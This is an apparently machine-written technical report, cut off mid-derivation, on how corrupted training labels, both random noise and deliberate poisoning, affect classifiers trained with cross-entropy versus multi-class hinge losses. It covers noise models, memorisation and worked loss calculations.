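# Corrupted training labels and how cross-entropy and hinge losses respond to them

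## Wrong labels, label poisoning and the losses compared

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as scanned pages into letters, memos and invoices. In supervised learning, it learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the name of the class to which the input supposedly belongs. Some of those labels are wrong. Researchers call random errors label noise and deliberate ones label poisoning. Both can lower the classifier's accuracy, and the amount depends partly on the loss function, the formula that turns a prediction and a label into a penalty during training. Cross-entropy is the most common loss function for neural networks. The hinge loss is an older alternative that comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap.

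### Scores, softmax and training

For each input the classifier computes one number per class, the score (or logit) of that class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Scores may be negative and need not add up to anything. To turn them into probabilities, most neural networks use the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With s(k) for the score of class k and K for the number of classes, the probability of class k is

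p(k) = exp s(k) / [exp s(1) + … + exp s(K)]

A classifier might give a page that really is a memo scores of 2 for memo, 0.5 for letter and 0 for invoice. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, their sum is 10.04, and the probabilities are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

What the user of a classifier wants is few mistakes. But the count of mistakes jumps in whole steps, and Wang and Scott (2020), in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*, note that one typically cannot minimise it efficiently. Training therefore minimises a smoother stand-in, the average of a loss over the n training examples:

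(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

A neural network approaches the minimum in many small steps, each adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on a few examples. The label affects these steps only through the loss, so training on a memo labeled "letter" raises the letter score and lowers the memo score, just as training on a real letter would.

### The losses by formula

Cross-entropy is minus the (natural) logarithm of the softmax probability of the labelled class. Writing y for the labelled class,

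cross-entropy = −log p(y) = log Σₖ exp(s(k) − s(y))

where the sum runs over all K classes. The value shrinks towards zero as the labelled class pulls ahead, but never reaches it. With only two classes a single score s is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other. If t is +1 or −1 according to the label, cross-entropy becomes log(1 + exp(−t·s)), which goes by the name of logistic loss.

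The two-class hinge loss is

hinge = max(0, 1 − t·s)

The hinge loss is exactly zero when the score is on the labelled side by at least 1, and it grows linearly as the score falls below that margin. The number 1 is a convention, since the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

There is more than one way to carry the hinge loss over to many classes, and the choice matters later. The Crammer-Singer loss compares the labelled class with its strongest rival only, while the Weston-Watkins loss adds up the shortfalls against every rival:

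Crammer-Singer = max(0, 1 + max over k ≠ y of s(k) − s(y))

Weston-Watkins = Σ over k ≠ y of max(0, 1 + s(k) − s(y))

With two classes there is only one rival, and the two formulas coincide. For the memo above, the losses under the right label and under one wrong label are these:

| Loss | Label "memo" (right) | Label "letter" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 1.81 |
| Crammer-Singer | 0 | 2.5 |
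| Weston-Watkins | 0 | 3.0 |

Under the right label, memo leads letter by 1.5 and invoice by 2. Both leads exceed the margin, so both hinge losses are zero and the page would no longer affect training with either of them. Cross-entropy is still 0.31. Under the wrong label, letter trails memo by 1.5, which is 2.5 short of the required lead, so the Crammer-Singer loss is 2.5. Letter also leads invoice by only 0.5, and Weston-Watkins adds that shortfall of 0.5. Cross-entropy rises by exactly 1.5, the gap between the memo and letter scores, because changing the label does not change the sum of exponentials.

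All three losses are unbounded above. If the memo score were 20 instead of 2, the wrong label would give a loss of about 19.5 under cross-entropy, 20.5 under Crammer-Singer and 21 under Weston-Watkins. The losses are nearly the same on a single badly mislabelled example, so comparing the formulas there explains little.

Cross-entropy and the Crammer-Singer loss are in fact close relatives. Zhu, Ying and Yang (2021), in *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification*, write both as cases of one formula with an adjustable temperature λ:

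λ · log[(1/K) Σₖ exp((s(k) + c(k) − s(y))/λ)]

Here c(k) is the margin for every rival class and zero for the labelled class. As λ falls to zero, the largest term dominates and the expression becomes the Crammer-Singer loss. At λ = 1 it is cross-entropy with a margin added, up to a constant. One can therefore think of cross-entropy as a softened Crammer-Singer loss, in which all rival classes contribute to the loss, with the highest-scoring one contributing most.

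Two other losses serve as points of comparison in work on noise. Mean absolute error (MAE), applied to softmax probabilities, is 1 − p(y) up to a constant factor. The unhinged loss is the hinge loss without its floor at zero, so in the two-class case simply 1 − t·s. Both are symmetric losses, meaning that if one adds up the loss over all possible labels, the total is the same whatever the scores are. For the memo, MAE is 0.264, 0.836 and 0.900 under the three labels, which makes 2, and any other scores would also give 2. Cross-entropy lacks the property: its total is 4.42 for the memo's scores and 3.30 when all three scores are equal. The hinge losses in the table lack it too. (Symmetric noise, defined below, is a different thing with an unfortunately similar name.)

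### Where wrong labels come from

In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) attributes wrong labels to human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines, failing sensors, and deliberate manipulation in areas such as finance and online platforms. Much labelling is now done without a person looking at each example. Programmers write rules that assign labels in bulk or let an earlier model label new data, and a model that is biased in some region of the inputs can mislabel more than half of the examples there. Web scraping also introduces wrong labels. WebVision consists of more than 2.4 million images returned by web queries on 1,000 concepts, and Zhu and colleagues put its share of noisy data at 20%.

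Carefully built benchmarks also contain wrong labels. ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, took its labels largely from search queries and from crowd workers with minimal training. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had earlier estimated an error rate of at least 6% for the same set. That figure was a lower bound because people checked only the labels an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Both estimates are for test data, so they don't directly give the error rate in the training images.

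The best recent measurement of label errors in training data comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes that came out of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers inspect every document over roughly two years, using written criteria for each class. The project lead reviewed every doubtful or negative verdict. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and the rate in the training portion was almost the same. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated a somewhat lower rate from a sample of 16,000 documents.

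That total combines different kinds of problems. In 3.84% of the documents, the label was wrong and another class was right. Another 1.49% fitted two or more classes, including the one on the label. The largest group, 5.17%, fitted no class, so these documents had no correct label. The usual mathematical models of label noise assume that every input has a true class on the list, so they strictly describe only the 3.84%.

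The errors also follow a pattern. Of the "letter" labels, 31.3% were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the "resume" labels. The reviewers gave another class to 3,878 of the supposed letters, and 3,253 of these were memos. Larson and Leach point out that systematic errors like these make automatic error detection fail, because the usual detectors check each label against the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. The model learns the mistake and predicts the wrong label with high confidence.

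### Three kinds of noise

The noise rate ρ is the probability that a training label is wrong. It does not determine which wrong label appears or which inputs are affected, and the standard noise models differ on these points.

Under symmetric noise, also called uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. For an input whose true class is certain, the noisy label distribution, meaning the probability of each label after corruption, is then

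true class: 1 − ρ

each other class: ρ/(K − 1)

With ten classes and a noise rate ρ of 0.6, an example keeps its true label with probability 0.4 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.067. Most labels are wrong, but the true label is still six times as common as any single wrong one. With K classes, the true label stays the most probable as long as 1 − ρ > ρ/(K − 1), or equivalently ρ < 1 − 1/K. This limit is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.5 for two. When ρ is between 0.5 and the limit, the true label is the most common but not a majority. With two classes this range is empty, which is one reason why results about the two-class hinge loss need not carry over to its multi-class versions.

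Papers do not agree on how to state the amount of symmetric noise. Many experimenters go through the labels and, with some probability ξ, replace a label by a fresh draw from all K classes. The draw hits the old label one time in K and leaves it intact, so the share of wrong labels is smaller than ξ:

ρ = ξ(1 − 1/K)

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same conversion, with each wrong class receiving ξ/K. In this convention the effect of the noise is easy to see even for inputs that are ambiguous to begin with. If q(k) is the probability of class k before corruption, the probability afterwards is

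(1 − ξ)·q(k) + ξ/K

a blend of the clean distribution with a flat one. The blend keeps the order of the classes for every ξ below 1, though it narrows the differences between them.

Zhu and colleagues use the redraw convention, with ξ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With 11 classes, the fewest in any of their datasets, the highest setting gives a noise rate of 0.82, so the true class keeps 18% of the labels and each of the ten others gets about 8%. They justify that setting by comparing 0.9 with the limit 1 − 1/K, but the limit applies to ρ, so the real distance from it is larger than they suggest. All figures for symmetric noise below are values of ρ, the share of labels that are wrong, converted where a paper counts redraws.

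Symmetric noise is convenient for theory but rare in practice. Memos, for example, are mislabeled as letters far more often than as resumes. Class-dependent noise allows for this by letting the wrong label depend on the true class. *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) specifies that the input may influence the corruption only through its true class. A table can describe this noise, with a row for every true class, a column for every label, and each row adding up to 1. In their experiments on printed letters, Zhu and colleagues swapped labels between lookalikes, B with D, C with G, and O with Q. Swaps need no conversion, because the replacement is always a different class. But the limit is much lower than for symmetric noise, because all of a class's wrong labels go to one other class. If 30% of the Bs become Ds, the row for B has 0.7 under B and 0.3 under D.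 At 50%, the labels no longer distinguish B from D, however many classes there are.

A measured error rate may not be the rate that belongs in such a table. In RVL-CDIP, 31.3% of the documents labeled "letter" are mislabeled, but the noise model uses the share of true memos that carry a wrong label. Larson and Leach's counts imply that roughly 12% of true memos are labeled "letter".

Input-dependent noise drops the last restriction, so two inputs of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label. Scanned cheques in RVL-CDIP are an example. Larson and Leach count them as "budget" under their criteria, but found that cheques made up 8.8% of a "budget" sample and 3.8% of an equal-sized "invoice" sample. A cheque therefore has about a 30% chance of carrying the wrong label, while budget documents as a whole have about an 8% chance of being labelled "invoice". Theorists often tie the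 error probability to the distance from the boundary between classes, reasoning that annotators make their mistakes on borderline cases. Diochnos describes two standard versions for two classes. Massart noise keeps the error probability for every input below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Tsybakov noise lets it come arbitrarily close to one half, as long as such inputs are rare enough. An intermediate model, which *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls simple non-uniform noise, lets the rate vary with the input but keeps all wrong labels equally likely.

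### Noise and poisoning

Label poisoning means deliberately changing training labels to harm the trained classifier. The attacker looks at the data before choosing which labels to change, whereas in label noise a random process determines which labels are wrong. Diochnos adds that a poisoner has a budget, which is a maximum number of changes fixed in advance. Noise has only a rate, so the number of wrong labels varies from one dataset to the next.

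Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Symmetric noise at a rate of 0.05 produces about 50 wrong labels, typically give or take seven, scattered over the whole set. A poisoner who can change 50 labels also corrupts 5% of the set, but can concentrate the changes in one place. If the set contains 80 pages of a particular type, the attacker can mislabel 50 of them, so that most pages of that type have the wrong label. The share of wrong labels is therefore a much weaker guide to the damage from poisoning than to the damage from noise, and a guarantee against symmetric noise does not cover an attacker who changes the same number of labels.

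Some kinds of label corruption have features of both noise and poisoning. In malicious classification noise, a coin toss for each example determines whether an adversary may choose its label. Diochnos counts this as noise because chance picks the examples. He counts "nasty" classification noise, in which the adversary sees the whole dataset and picks the examples, as poisoning despite its name. This report also classifies corruption by whether chance or an adversary picks the examples.

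Why does cross-entropy usually tolerate wrong labels better than the multi-class hinge loss, and when does it not?

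## How wrong labels lower accuracy

Wrong labels harm a classifier in two ways, whichever loss it trains with. They make it harder to tell which classifier is best, so training needs more examples to reach the same accuracy. A flexible classifier can also memorise the wrong labels, fitting them exactly, and then tends to make similar errors on new inputs. More data helps with the first problem but may not help with memorisation, because a large enough network can fit the additional wrong labels too.

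### Random flips keep the ranking

Take two classes and flip every label with probability ρ, regardless of the input. Let e be the true error of some classifier, the share of inputs on which it is wrong. It disagrees with the observed label in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier wrong, which has probability (1 − ρ)·e, or the label is wrong and the classifier right, which has probability ρ·(1 − e). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. The sum is

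observed error = (1 − ρ)·e + ρ·(1 − e) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e

Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the noise model in 1988. For every ρ below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the classifier with the lower true error also has the lower observed error. At ρ = 0.3, true errors of 5% and 10% become observed errors of 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. A perfect classifier would have an observed error of 30%, so if the candidates include one, the lowest observed error on a large noisy sample is an estimate of the noise rate.

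In a small sample, luck can easily reverse a difference of two points. Suppose someone has N candidate classifiers, one of them perfect, and picks the one with the fewest disagreements on n noisy examples. The pick should have a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In observed error, the perfect classifier and one with true error ε differ by ε·(1 − 2ρ), and measuring every candidate to within half that difference rules out a bad choice. The number of examples needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the precision, and Diochnos arrives at

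n ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ) / [ε²·(1 − 2ρ)²]

With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, the part of the formula without ρ comes to about 14,000 examples. Noise multiplies that number:

| Noise rate ρ | 1 − 2ρ | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.56 | about 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | about 88,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | about 1,400,000 |

A noise rate of 10% therefore raises the sufficient number of examples relatively little, while going from 30% to 45% multiplies it by sixteen. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Diochnos mentions a tighter bound by Laird. He also shows that malicious classification noise makes the task no harder in this sense.

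The same counting works for K classes under symmetric noise, except that a mistaken classifier now agrees with a wrong label only one time in K − 1:

observed error = ρ + [1 − ρK/(K − 1)]·e

With ten classes and ρ = 0.3, the factor in brackets is 0.67, so the sample must grow 2.25-fold, compared with 6.25-fold for two classes. Even at ρ = 0.6, which would make learning two classes hopeless, nine times the data is enough by this estimate. But the argument assumes a learner that counts mistakes. Training minimises a loss instead, and whether that also preserves the ranking depends on the loss.

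### Learning when most labels are wrong

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how well real networks learn from a weak signal. They kept all the correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each. With ten classes and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels are right, ten of them by chance, so ρ is about 0.89, just under the limit of 0.9.

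On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a four-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images at that setting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% with α = 10, or ρ = 0.82. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network trained with α = 5 included the right class in its top five predictions for 70% of the test images. Simpler models did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40% on MNIST at α = 100.

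To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correctly labelled examples at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, in addition to the randomly labelled ones. The factor in brackets above equals 1/(1 + α), so the ranking argument implies that the total sample must grow as (1 + α)² and its correctly labelled part as 1 + α. Between α = 10 and α = 50, the correctly labelled part should therefore grow by a factor of 4.6, close to the measured 5. The agreement may be partly luck, since the bound describes a choice among listed candidates and not the training of a network, but it suggests that the weak signal was the main obstacle here and memorisation a minor one.

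The set-up helped to limit memorisation. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, so each image appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones. A classifier cannot fit contradictory labels on one image, so its best guess is the most frequent label, which is the correct one. They also tested MNIST with 2,500 correct labels and noisy examples drawn from other images, and the results were essentially the same. They picked the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each noise level. Larger batches (more examples per step) also helped, which they attribute to the effects of random labels roughly cancelling within a batch while those of the correct labels add up.

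Randomly labelled images from outside the ten classes lowered accuracy less. When they came from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, accuracy fell only half as much, and images of pure static had no noticeable effect. About half of the mislabelled documents in RVL-CDIP fit no class. If the finding carries over to scanned pages, those documents are less harmful than the memos labelled "letter".

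### Noise that favours one wrong class

The strength of the signal depends on the right label's lead in probability over the most likely wrong label. At ρ = 0.4 with ten classes, symmetric noise gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and each wrong label 0.044, a lead of 0.556. If every mislabeled B is labeled D and every mislabeled D is labeled B, the lead is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the lead, so telling B from D takes about 25 times as many examples as with clean labels, compared with 3.2 times under symmetric noise at the same rate.

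One-way noise can be more harmful because it can change the most probable label. Suppose that 70% of a group of similar pages are memos and 30% are letters, and that 30% of the memos are mislabeled "letter" while all the letters keep their correct label. The label "memo" has a frequency of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and "letter" has 0.51. The best classifier on the noisy data calls every such page a letter, and more of the same data only makes this result more likely. With two-way flips at the same 30% rate, "memo" would still be the more frequent label, at 0.58. In *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, Toner (2025) identifies symmetric noise as the only noise model that always preserves the most probable class. He also argues that class-dependent noise preserves it in the standard image experiments, because the true class of a curated photograph is rarely in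 doubt.

Rolnick and colleagues tested class-dependent noise by training convolutional networks on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one and making one wrong label increasingly common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that label was almost as common as the right one. It made little difference whether networks easily confuse its class with the true one.

Results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) report cross-entropy accuracies that Zhang and Sabuncu measured on a 34-layer network. With about 20% of labels wrong, the network was about equally accurate under symmetric noise (58.7%) and class-dependent noise (59.2%). With about 40% wrong, its accuracy was 48.2% under symmetric noise but 42.7% under class-dependent noise. Under class-dependent noise, the probabilities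 of the right label and its wrong rival are 0.8 and 0.2 at the lower noise rate, but 0.6 and 0.4 at the higher one. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the damage when one wrong label is nearly as common as the right one.

### Networks can fit any labels

In the ranking argument, the candidates are fixed and few compared with the data. A modern neural network often has more parameters than training examples, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that such a network can easily fit wrong labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100%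 on the training set, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels without changing the training settings, and fitting these labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Networks could even fit images of random pixels. On ImageNet, with over a million random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy reached 95.2%, and it was still around 90% with the usual measures against overfitting. One exception was AlexNet, an older network, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels under weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

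Partly random labels matter more for the study of label noise than fully random ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of random labels on CIFAR-10 from none to all, the networks fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90%. The researchers concluded that a network learns whatever signal is left and fits the rest by brute force. Training accuracy doesn't show which of these happened on a given example.

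### Right labels first, wrong labels later

However, networks take time to memorise wrong labels. Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 40% of the labels (ρ = 0.36). Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many training images with a wrong label, but later it predicted the wrong labels.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when memorisation happens in multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training examples at ρ = 0.2 and 83% at ρ = 0.8, and had memorised at most 3% of them. Memorisation began around epoch 10 to 12, was half complete by epoch 18 to 23, and covered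 96–98% of the wrong labels after 200 epochs. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation was visible on the training examples, so stopping training when memorisation becomes visible is too late.

A deep network is not necessary for this sequence. Liu and colleagues prove it for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on two tight clusters of points, with slightly fewer input dimensions than training examples. Before memorisation sets in, this classifier puts more than 99.99% of the mislabelled examples into their true class. At the start all examples influence the parameters about equally, and most have the right label, so the classifier moves in the right direction. As it fits the correctly labelled examples, their influence shrinks and that of the mislabelled ones grows. With so many dimensions there is enough room to fit them all in the end. (How fast an example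 loses its influence depends on the loss.)

In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), however, models fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and the gap was larger when wrong labels were rare. The models quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy improved substantially only later, a delay known as grokking. This held for three optimisers, the procedures that compute the training steps. Stopping early would have missed the improvement in test accuracy. Early stopping presumably works for photographs because images of one class resemble each other, which makes the right labels easier to fit, whereas the arithmetic tasks lack this similarity.

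### What a memorising network predicts on new inputs

A simple assumption turns memorisation into numbers. Suppose that on new inputs the network's predictions have the same distribution as the noisy labels, so that it calls 12% of true memos "letter" if 12% of memos had that label in training. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, state this as a claim about networks with enough capacity and draw out the consequences. The network's accuracy on clean test labels is then

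clean accuracy = 1 − ρ

If the test labels contain the same symmetric noise, prediction and label agree when both are right or when both are wrong in the same way:

agreement with noisy labels = (1 − ρ)² + ρ²/(K − 1)

For ρ = 0.4 and K = 10, the memorising network has a clean accuracy of 0.6 and agrees with the noisy test labels at a rate of 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 0.378. A perfect classifier would have a clean accuracy of 1 and agree with 60% of the noisy labels. Noisy test labels therefore understate both classifiers' accuracy but preserve their ranking, by the same argument as for random flips. When each class has a single wrong label, the memorising network's agreement becomes (1 − ρ)² + ρ², or 0.52 at ρ = 0.4. It is then only 8 points below the perfect classifier instead of 22, so memorisation is harder to detect with noisy test labels. Toner has developed a rule for stopping training early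 that requires neither clean validation labels nor the noise rate.

To test the claim, Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half, trained a 110-layer network on one noisy half for 200 epochs and evaluated it on the other. Agreement followed the quadratic formula across noise rates, sometimes falling slightly below it, which they attributed to errors the network would make even without noise. At ρ = 0.7, the table of true against predicted classes closely matched the noise table, although training accuracy was only 58% because the training procedure kept shifting and mirroring the images. A network can therefore reproduce the noise on new inputs without perfectly memorising its training labels.

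The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much early stopping helps. Liu and colleagues list figures from an earlier paper for the highest accuracy that an 18-layer network reached at any point during cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10. In the table below, the last column is calculated, not measured, and the noise rates are converted from redraw rates.

| Noise rate ρ | Highest accuracy during training | 1 − ρ (full memorisation) |
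|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 86.8% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 79.4% | 55% |
| 0.72 | 62.9% | 28% |
| 0.81 | 42.7% | 19% |

The peak accuracies are slightly inflated, because finding the best time to stop training requires clean labels. Even so, training too long would account for most of the accuracy lost at ρ = 0.45. At ρ = 0.81, much of the drop comes from the weak signal, since the network gets only 42.7% even at its peak. Rolnick's network reached 85% at almost the same noise rate. It was deeper, but it also had all 50,000 correct labels to learn from, while a training set with 81% of its labels wrong has about 9,500.

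That comparison also shows that 1 − ρ can be far too low. At α = 100 on MNIST it would give an accuracy of 11%, but the network reached 91%. The formula describes a network that behaves as if it copied the label of one similar training example. A network that in effect averages over many similar examples predicts their most common label, which is the correct one under symmetric noise below the limit. Early stopping, contradictory labels on the same image and limited capacity all make this averaging more likely. Chen and colleagues themselves got higher accuracy than the formula gives by training a smaller, 32-layer network for only 50 epochs. But 1 − ρ is too high for a network that is inaccurate even when trained on clean labels. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers classified only 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training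 on clean labels.

### Pretrained models

The older experiments trained every network from scratch. Classifiers now often start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from another large dataset and so might be less prone to memorising wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested two image models pretrained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network. They trained both further with plain cross-entropy for 40 epochs, deliberately past the peak of test accuracy. Much of the label noise came from real human mistakes. In CIFAR-10N, human annotators had relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images, and in the worst version 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

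By the end of training, the models had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels, so pretraining doesn't prevent memorisation. The early phase before memorisation still occurred, and after two epochs the mislabelled examples stood out by their high loss. After 40 epochs on the noisiest human labels, the models' predictions differed from at most 1% of the wrong labels. Anyone who looks for labelling errors by comparing a finished model's predictions with its training labels would therefore find hardly any.

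Li and colleagues then flagged suspicious examples based on how each would change the parameters, and retrained without them. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points. Losing some data therefore hardly matters for pretrained models on these datasets, so the main harm came from fitting the wrong labels, not from a shortage of signal. The experiment separates these two kinds of harm better than the older work does. The gain is large partly because the training ran so long, and a user who stops after a few epochs would see a smaller improvement.

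Language models show a similar sequence. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT, a pretrained language model, went through fitting, settling and memorisation phases when trained on noisy labels. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that at noise rates of 20–60%, methods that adjust only a small set of parameters were generally more robust than retraining the whole model. They attribute this to these methods' limited capacity to memorise labels. Someone adapting a pretrained model can limit both the number of trainable parameters and the number of epochs without knowing which labels are wrong.

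## What each loss predicts when data are unlimited

The argument that random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers applies to a learner that counts mistakes. A learner that minimises a loss can end up with a different classifier, however much data it has. To find out when this happens, we assume that the training data are unlimited, that the model can give any input any scores, and that training reaches the exact minimum. Changing one input's scores then doesn't affect the others, so we can work out the best scores for each input separately.

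Let q(k) be the share of that input's training labels that name class k, in other words its noisy label distribution. The best scores are those with the lowest expected loss:

q(1) × [loss under label 1] + … + q(K) × [loss under label K]

A loss is consistent if, for every possible q, these scores are highest for the most probable class. That means the most probable class under the noisy labels, so if corruption has made "letter" the most frequent label on a group of memos, a model that minimises a consistent loss will classify those memos as "letter".

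### Two classes

With two classes, let q be the share of labels that are +1. The expected logistic loss is

q·log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − q)·log(1 + exp(s))

and its minimum lies at s = log[q/(1 − q)]. This score is positive exactly when q is above one half. For the hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 + s) = 1 − (2q − 1)s

which is a straight line in s. If q is above one half, the line falls until s = 1, and beyond that point the loss rises again. The best score is therefore +1 for any majority of positive labels, however narrow, and −1 for any majority of negative ones. When q goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the best logistic score goes from 0.85 to 2.20, while the best hinge score stays at 1. So one can read the label frequencies off the logistic score, but the hinge score shows only which label is more common.

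Symmetric noise below one half does not change which class is more common, so minimizing either loss still gives the right class. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, prove this for the support vector machine when the inputs lie in a bounded region, and present the result as a counterpoint to earlier claims that label noise badly hurts such machines. In a simulation with 30% of labels flipped, their support vector machine was fairly robust, especially with large samples. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, stayed above the lowest possible error of 7.0% even with large samples, although the noise had not changed the best classifier.

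Cannings and colleagues also cover noise rates that differ between the classes and from input to input. Suppose a page is a memo with probability p, where p is above one half, and the noise rates are ρ(memo) and ρ(letter), with a sum below 1. The most probable class stays the same if

ρ(memo) − ρ(letter) < (2p − 1)·[1 − ρ(memo) − ρ(letter)]

Of the pages discussed earlier, 70% are memos, and 30% of the memos are mislabelled "letter", so the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.28. The condition narrowly fails, and "letter" becomes the more frequent label. If 80% of the pages were memos, the right side would be 0.42 and "memo" would remain the more frequent label. With either loss, the classifier that minimises it predicts the more frequent noisy label.

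### Ten classes, with most labels wrong

The multi-class losses do differ. In the earlier example of ten classes and symmetric noise at ρ = 0.6, the true class keeps 40% of the labels and each of the nine others gets 6.7%. The nine wrong classes are interchangeable, and all three losses are convex, meaning that the average of two solutions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. At least one best solution therefore gives the nine wrong classes the same score. We can set that score to zero and let m be the score of the true class, which is then also its lead.

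For cross-entropy, the expected loss is

log Σₖ exp s(k) − Σₖ q(k)·s(k)

The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to s(k) is p(k) − q(k), the softmax probability minus the label frequency. At the minimum every slope is zero, so the softmax probabilities equal the label frequencies. The true class is six times as frequent as any other, so its score exceeds each of the others by m = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The classifier assigns the true class a probability of only 0.4 but still predicts it.

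Under the Crammer-Singer loss, a right label gives a loss of 1 − m for any m between 0 and 1. Under a wrong label, the strongest rival is the true class, which is ahead by m, so the loss is 1 + m. The expected loss is

0.4(1 − m) + 0.6(1 + m) = 1 + 0.2m

The loss rises whether the true class scores above or below the others, so it is lowest at m = 0, where all ten classes tie.

The Weston-Watkins loss adds up the shortfalls against nine rivals. A right label gives 9(1 − m). A wrong label gives 1 + m for the comparison with the true class and 1 for each of the eight other wrong classes, which makes 9 + m. The expected loss is

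0.4 × 9(1 − m) + 0.6(9 + m) = 9 − 3m

This falls until m = 1, where it reaches 6, and then rises. The true class therefore gets the highest score, with a lead of 1.

The difference comes from the slope of each loss, which sets the force with which a label moves the true class's score. With Crammer-Singer, right labels push the score up and wrong labels push it down with equal force. Wrong labels are more numerous, so the net force is downwards. With Weston-Watkins, the loss compares the true class with nine rivals when the label is right but with only one class when it is wrong, so the upward force is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and the downward force is 0.6. With cross-entropy, the force depends on p, the probability the classifier currently gives the true class. A right label pushes the score up with force 1 − p and a wrong one pushes it down with force p, so the forces balance when 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6p,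 at p = 0.4.

The same calculation at other noise rates gives these leads for the true class:

| Noise rate ρ | Cross-entropy | Crammer-Singer | Weston-Watkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.79 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

For any K, the expected Crammer-Singer loss is 1 + (2ρ − 1)m, which falls as m grows only if ρ is below one half. The expected Weston-Watkins loss is (K − 1) − [K(1 − ρ) − 1]m, which falls as m grows as long as the true class keeps more than 1/K of the labels. Cross-entropy has the same limit, since the true class then remains the most frequent label. With 1,000 classes, Weston-Watkins and cross-entropy would tolerate symmetric noise of almost 99.9%, while Crammer-Singer would fail above 50%.

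### Why Crammer-Singer needs a majority

The one-half threshold does not depend on the noise being symmetric. Take any scores, and let d be the lead of the top class over the runner-up and q the top class's share of the labels. When the label names the top class, the Crammer-Singer loss is at least 1 − d. When it names any other class, that class trails by at least d, so the loss is at least 1 + d. The expected loss is then at least

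q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 + d) = 1 + (1 − 2q)d

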